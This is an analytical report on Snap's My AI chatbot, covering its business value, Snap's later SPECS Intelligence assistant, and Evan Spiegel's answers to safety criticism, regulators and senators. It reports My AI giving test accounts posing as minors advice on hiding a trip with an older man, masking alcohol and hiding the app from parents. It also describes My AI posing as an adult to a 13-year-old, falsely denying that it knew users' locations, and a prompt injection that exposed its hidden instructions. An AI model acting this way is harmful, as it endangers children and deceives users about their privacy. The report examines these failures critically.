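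My AI's part in this recovery is hard to find. The investor letters and remarks from 2024 to 2026 described earlier report growth in its American use but attach no dollar figure to it. Nobody mentioned My AI when Snap (2026) took analysts' questions on its second-quarter results. Spiegel credited Snap's growth to better advertising tools and sales work. Conversions, the purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for, had risen by 56% in a year, and he named Sponsored Snaps and automated campaigns as newer products that advertisers were adopting.

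Two of the analysts on that call had prompted Spiegel's main statements on intent in 2023. Sheridan, who had asked the question in July of that year, now asked about Snap's mix of revenue, and Spiegel talked about subscriptions, paid storage and the company's augmented-reality glasses. Walmsley, who had asked about the signal from My AI in April 2023 and was now at Mizuho, asked how much Sponsored Snaps contributed. The first question Snap (2025) took on its second-quarter results was also about that format, so analysts had been interested in it for at least a year.

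Much of the growth came from sources other than advertising. Snap's "other revenue", mostly subscriptions, rose 85% in the second quarter of 2026. Advertising revenue grew by only 4% in the third quarter, according to Sostav's *Рекламная выручка Snap выросла на 4% на фоне снижения бюджетов брендов* (2026), a Russian trade press report. My AI may have helped sell the first subscriptions, when only subscribers could use it. But the number of subscribers kept rising after Snap announced that the chatbot would be free for everyone, so access to it is unlikely to have been the main attraction.

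The intent signal may still have worked. If Snap feeds My AI's conversations into its ranking system, any benefit would show up in its overall advertising results, and some of the 56% could be due to the signal. Snap could test this by ranking advertisements with the signal for some users and without it for others, then comparing what the two groups bought.

Snap has published results of this kind for Sponsored Snaps, which it says produce 22% more conversions at nearly 20% lower cost per action. A similar figure for My AI would be excellent publicity with advertisers. Snap hasn't published one in three years, most likely because the effect is small or because Snap makes little use of the signal.

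### SPECS Intelligence

By 2026 Spiegel was linking the future of AI at Snap mainly to its $2,195 glasses, SPECS. In a results statement that spring, Snap quoted him on the company's "long-term opportunity in intelligent eyewear". Marketing Mind reported that when he introduced the glasses in June, he said that with them AI was "not intelligence trapped in a chat box". He did not name My AI, which is a chat box.

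SPECS Intelligence, the assistant that Snap announced on 16 September 2026, is part of this plan. Snap's *Latest Product News* describes it as an "anticipatory AI service" for iPhone, Mac and the glasses. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Snapchat launches its own AI* calls it "Snap Intelligence", but the article uses the correct name. SPECS Intelligence is separate from My AI, and it is unclear whether the two share any technology or data.

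*Snap Launches Specs Intelligence* (Abdullahi, 2026) explains that users connect accounts from other companies to the service, which then prepares them for meetings and coordinates their travel without being asked. The service also sorts information into "Corners", such as family and work, and tracks long-term goals. Spiegel said it was designed to help people "spend less time managing your life and more time living it".

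This is a much more ambitious way of learning what people want than My AI, and it departs from Spiegel's reasoning in 2023. He valued My AI then because users stated their wishes, so Snap no longer had to infer them. An assistant that acts before users ask has to infer their wishes from the contents of the accounts they have connected.

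## Spiegel's answers to safety criticism

Critics began publishing My AI's failures within two weeks of its launch. On 10 March 2023, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, tweeted the results of a test in which his colleague Aza Raskin signed up to Snapchat as a 13-year-old girl. According to the post, archived as the AI Incident Database's *Report 3000* (2023), My AI told the girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man, and how to make losing her virginity on her 13th birthday special.

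Dazed gives more of the exchange. When Raskin mentioned a new relationship with someone 18 years older, My AI replied, "That's great news!" Along with candles and music, it recommended safe sex, which Harris's short summary left out. The omission hardly matters, since a sensible adult who heard about this trip would have tried to stop it.

Four days later, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* published his own test, *Snapchat tried to make a safe AI*. He posed as a 15-year-old boy, and My AI explained how to mask the smell of alcohol. When he told it his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, it suggested moving the app to a device they didn't know about. Both testers were adults looking for failures, so their results show that unsuitable advice was easy to get, but they don't measure how often real teenagers got it.

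On 21 March, US Senator Michael Bennet cited both tests in a letter to Spiegel and the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Bennet (2023) added that researchers had got My AI to tell a child how to cover up a bruise before a visit from child protection officials. He asked the companies what protections they had for young users, whether they had assessed the harms before release, how they audited their models, what data they kept and how many staff worked on AI safety. He asked for answers by 28 April. Snap announced My AI's release to all users nine days before that deadline.

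In early May, Bennet told Axios (2023) that the replies ran "the gamut", from unconvincing plans for new internal procedures to requests for outside scrutiny. He did not say what Snap had written.

In April 2023, users also found that My AI gave false answers about whether it knew their location. The undated assessment *My AI*, by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, warned that the chatbot's friendliness could lead young users to form a one-sided attachment to it.

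| Criticism | Public reply | Who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable advice in the tests of March 2023 | New safeguards, announced on 4 and 19 April 2023 | Snap, then Spiegel |
| Bennet's five questions, 21 March 2023 | No published letter known | Nobody in public |
| False answers about location, April 2023 | A statement to Fortune, then a post on 26 April | A spokesperson, then Snap |
| One-sided attachment (Common Sense Media) | No direct reply known | Nobody in public |

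### Safety by design

Spiegel gave his main reply at the Snap Partner Summit on 19 April 2023. Mediaweek's *Snapchat reveals the future of AI-powered chatbot, My AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that Snap had been applying its "safety by design approach" to My AI. He admitted that the chatbot was far from perfect, but did not mention Raskin, Fowler or Bennet in the quoted remarks. Snap had described most of the safeguards in a post on 4 April:

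- An age signal tells My AI how old a user is, based on the date of birth on the account, even if the user never mentions it.
- Moderation technology from OpenAI assesses how severe potentially harmful content is.
- Snap can temporarily suspend a user's access to My AI for misuse.
- Parents can see whether and how often their teenagers chat with My AI, through Snapchat's parental controls, called Family Center.

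Safety by design ordinarily means dealing with hazards before a product is released. Snap announced these four measures after the launch, when an account registered to a 13-year-old could already use My AI. Snap first released it to subscribers and learned from their conversations, which was more cautious than giving it to everyone at once. But Snap has written that its AI features "have always undergone strict review". If so, Snap missed or accepted a problem in its review before launch that Raskin found within eleven days.

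The age signal might not have prevented the failures in the tests, because My AI already had the relevant information in both cases and still gave bad advice. Fowler had told My AI that he was 15, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat’s AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet*, and Raskin's questions were about a 13th birthday. The signal is more useful for a child who doesn't mention an age, provided the child gave Snap a true date of birth.

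In its April post, Snap said it had learned about many potential misuses from people trying to trick the chatbot. Suspension is meant for those users, not for a girl who sincerely asks about a trip with an older man. Suspending her would stop the bad advice, but it wouldn't get her any help.

A parent and teenager must both join Family Center before the parent can see how often the teenager chats, and the parent can't see what the chats say. By February 2024, parents could also block My AI. But only about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's, or 0.7% of Snapchat's 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17. Spiegel gave these figures in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024).

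### The written answers to the Senate

Spiegel submitted these answers on 28 February 2024, four weeks after testifying to the committee about child safety. Much of the text reads like company copy, but it went to the Senate under his name. The answers mention My AI in two places.

Senator Josh Hawley asked how Snap tested whether products such as My AI were "safe and healthy for children". Spiegel described a "meticulous review process" and extra safeguards, including a message telling new users that My AI is a chatbot with limitations. He did not describe any tests involving children or findings about their health.

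When Senator Ted Cruz asked about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Spiegel confirmed that it had asked for details of how Snap trained My AI to control its replies.

Some answers that do not mention My AI are just as relevant. Senator Alex Padilla asked how often in four years Snap had blocked or withdrawn a product because it was unsafe for children. Spiegel explained how Snap reviews products but gave no number and no example, though an example would have been the best evidence that safety by design can stop a launch. He wrote frankly to another senator, "We cannot prevent minors from lying about their age." This also limits what the age signal can do.

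Spiegel reported that Snap's trust and safety budget had fallen from about $164 million in 2022 to $135 million in 2023, the year it launched My AI. The budget covers the whole app, so the cut does not show that Snap neglected the chatbot. He wrote that layoffs had not affected Snap's safety work.

In August 2023, Senator Mark Warner wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google and Snap about a Center for Countering Digital Hate study, which had found that all three companies' chatbots produced content promoting eating disorders (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Presses AI Companies to Stop Promoting Eating Disorders*, 2023). When Hawley later asked how Snap supported users who showed signs of eating disorders, Spiegel listed blocked searches and expert resources but did not say what My AI would do if a user asked it for a starvation diet.

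### The conformance rate

At the summit, Spiegel said that 99.5% of My AI's replies conformed to Snapchat's Community Guidelines, and he offered this figure as evidence of progress. Snap had measured it internally, and Spiegel did not say how many replies the company had checked or how it had chosen them.

Snap's subscribers were sending nearly 2 million messages a day at the time. If each message got one reply, a 0.5% failure rate meant about 10,000 non-conforming replies a day. Users sent at least 75 million messages a day after the general release, and the same rate would mean at least 375,000 such replies a day.

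The number also differs from Snap's other figures. In its post of 4 April, Snap put the non-conforming share at 0.01%, so the rate Spiegel announced fifteen days later was fifty times as high. Spiegel gave the 0.01% figure again in his written answers the following February. Snap may have changed its definition or its sample, or one of the figures may be a mistake. Neither Snap nor Spiegel explained the difference in these statements.

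Many of the failures were probably minor. Snap said the most common ones included My AI repeating an inappropriate word from a user's question, so 10,000 failures would not mean that My AI gave 10,000 children dangerous advice.

But dangerous advice could also pass as conforming. In the April post, Snap defined non-conforming language as text with references to violence, sexually explicit terms, illegal drugs, bullying, hate speech and similar subjects. "Setting the mood with candles or music" contains no explicit term, and neither does a suggestion for hiding an app from one's parents. These replies are harmful because of the user's age and the earlier part of the conversation. A reviewer who read the whole exchange might catch them, but a search for forbidden words would not. Common Sense Media found a similar weakness with biased replies, which it judged unlikely to trigger My AI's safeguards.

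An average over all replies would also hide failures in the conversations that matter most. Suppose one reply in a thousand went to a teenager asking about sex, alcohol or self-harm, and half of those were bad. They would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and My AI could still conform 99.5% of the time. A more useful figure would be the failure rate in those conversations alone, preferably measured by someone outside Snap.

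Common Sense Media repeated some of its earlier tests. It credited Snap with better parental controls, more warnings, and links to support when users raised mental health. But its reviewers could still "easily recreate" results similar to the earlier advice on sexual intimacy and hiding alcohol, using accounts that simulated underage users.

A case from September 2023 apparently involved a real child. The OECD's *Snapchat AI Chatbot Poses as Adult, Suggests Meeting 13-Year-Old Girl* (2023) records British press reports that My AI had pretended to be a 25-year-old man and asked a girl to meet. A 13-year-old who agrees to such a meeting has practised something dangerous, even though a chatbot cannot turn up. The reports cover one conversation and do not show how common such exchanges were, but they date from after Snap introduced the age signal.

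### "Sorry in advance"

Snap first addressed safety concerns about My AI in a disclaimer, before any critic had tested the chatbot. In the launch post of 27 February 2023, signed "Team Snapchat", Snap warned that people could trick My AI into saying almost anything, and added "sorry in advance!" It also told users not to rely on My AI for advice.

The warning was honest, but Snap was also encouraging people to ask My AI for advice. On a help page that Bennet quotes, it promoted My AI as a tool to "offer advice on the perfect gift" for a best friend's birthday. An adult can probably tell that it's safe to ask the chatbot about a present but not about a medical symptom. A 13-year-old is less likely to see the difference, especially when the chatbot answers both questions in the same cheerful tone.

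Snap's design also worked against the disclaimer. A student, David An, got My AI to reveal its hidden instructions by using a prompt injection, a message that makes a chatbot disregard its maker's restrictions. *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) reports that the instructions told it to act as a "kind, smart, and creative friend". Yet Snap did not give users the privacy of a conversation with a friend. In its post of 4 April, it had justified keeping their conversations with My AI on the ground that My AI was "a chatbot and not a real friend".

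The apology was easier to defend while My AI was an experiment for paying subscribers. After April 2023, My AI was at the top of every user's chat list. Common Sense Media noted that users had to buy a Snapchat+ subscription to opt out. A teenager who took the warning seriously would have had to pay Snap to remove My AI, unless a parent could restrict it through Family Center.

Spiegel discussed My AI again in May 2023 on journalist Kara Swisher's podcast. Swisher had also interviewed him at the summit. The published description of the Vox Media episode, *Snap’s Evan Spiegel on AI, AR, and – yes – TikTok*, mentions "challenges facing the company's AI chatbot" but does not include his answers.

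### False answers about location

The dispute over location began with screenshots in which My AI told a user that it did not know where they were, then gave the location of the nearest McDonald's. Kahn and Robison got similar results in their own conversations. The My AI instructions that An recovered included the user's city and local time, and a direction not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant.

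A Snap spokesperson replied that My AI might use location if the user had given Snapchat permission, and that an experimental chatbot could "occasionally produce incorrect answers". The first part was accurate. The second made the problem sound like a random error, although Snap's instruction to avoid the subject may well have contributed. But the quoted instruction did not tell My AI to deny having the information, so it does not prove that Snap meant to deceive anyone. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Kahn and Robison that lying requires intent, which chatbots lack, but that users could reasonably expect a straightforward answer about privacy settings.

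Snap gave a better reply five days later. It wrote in *An Explainer* (2023) that it had updated My AI to make clear when the chatbot knew a user's location and when it didn't, and that My AI might take a little time to register that someone had stopped sharing their location. This reply addressed the complaint and announced a specific correction, which Snap's replies on harmful advice seldom did. The post does not quote Spiegel.

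### Attachment and the wellbeing defence

Common Sense Media warned that young users could become attached to My AI, which it described as always available, encouraging and quick to agree. These traits could make the chatbot an attractive alternative to human company, and young users could come to believe that it was a genuine companion. In such a "parasocial" relationship, the user becomes attached to something that cannot return the feeling. This warning is harder to answer with filters, because every message in an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot can be polite and within the rules.

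None of the four safeguards deals directly with this. The parental view might reveal heavy use, but only to the few parents who have it. Spiegel has acknowledged deaths allegedly linked to chatbot relationships, though without mentioning My AI. He usually responds that Snapchat as a whole supports friendship, and cites the studies that associate using the app with better wellbeing. According to Video Highlight's *What comes after smartphones, with Evan Spiegel of Snap*, a summary of his Cheeky Pint interview, he contrasted Snapchat with TikTok and Instagram and attributed the difference to communication between friends.

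Evidence about messaging friends would apply to My AI only if people benefit from the conversation itself, whoever or whatever they are talking to. This is possible, since someone who cannot sleep and has nobody to write to at three in the morning may feel better after chatting with My AI. But a study of friends cannot show this, and there are good reasons to expect a difference. Friends have troubles of their own, disagree with each other and remember who helped them last time. Torney (2025), testifying to senators for Common Sense Media, said that AI companions offer teenagers "unlimited praise" without the healthy challenges of real relationships. Torney was describing companion products in general, but My AI shows the same trait in its readiness to agree.

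Spiegel's argument could even count against My AI. If friendship explains Snapchat's benefits, a chatbot reduces those benefits when it takes up time users would have spent with friends, though it may increase them when it helps friends agree on a restaurant. Snap could test this by hiding My AI from a random group of users for a few months, then comparing how often they and other users messaged their friends.

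At a Bloomberg conference in May 2024, Spiegel said that Snap wanted to "take responsibility" for users' experience, including child safety, according to The Star's *Snapchat is focused on making app safe, CEO Evan Spiegel says* (2024). He pointed out that the app connects people who know each other in the real world and is private by default. These features make it harder for an unknown adult to reach a child, but they don't affect what My AI tells the child.

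### Regulators, states and senators

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023. It suspected that Snap had not properly assessed My AI's privacy risks, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. It closed the investigation in May 2024, after Snap carried out a more thorough assessment.

In the United States, the FTC announced in January 2025 that it had referred to the Justice Department a complaint alleging that My AI posed risks and harms to young users. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair days later, dissented. A Snap spokesperson called the complaint inaccurate and said it identified no tangible harm. The Justice Department had announced no lawsuit by September 2025, when the FTC ordered Snap and six other companies to provide information about companion chatbots and children. This second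 inquiry is a study and involves no accusation that Snap broke the law.

Utah sued Snap in June 2025 over several features of Snapchat, including My AI. Its claims about the chatbot are allegations, not findings.

Senator Hawley wrote to Spiegel on 18 September 2025, asking for much of the information missing from Snap's public statements. He wanted all of Snap's safety tests of its chatbots' effects on children, and the number of hours users under 18 spent on the platform, with late-night use counted separately. He also asked Spiegel to describe every way the chatbots "simulate relationships, provide emotional validation, or otherwise foster dependency". Hawley set a deadline of 17 October 2025, but Snap does not appear to have published a reply.

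### The warning of public pushback

On Lenny's Podcast in late April 2026, Spiegel predicted public pushback against AI in general, but he was not answering criticism of My AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Snap CEO praises AI for writing two-thirds of the company’s code*, also reports his view that the industry should put humanity first and make sure its tools serve human goals as well as business ones.

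Spiegel said technology leaders have to tell people that AI is "really dangerous" without making everyone afraid. Snap had faced a small version of this dilemma in February 2023, when it had to warn teenagers about a chatbot it also wanted them to use.
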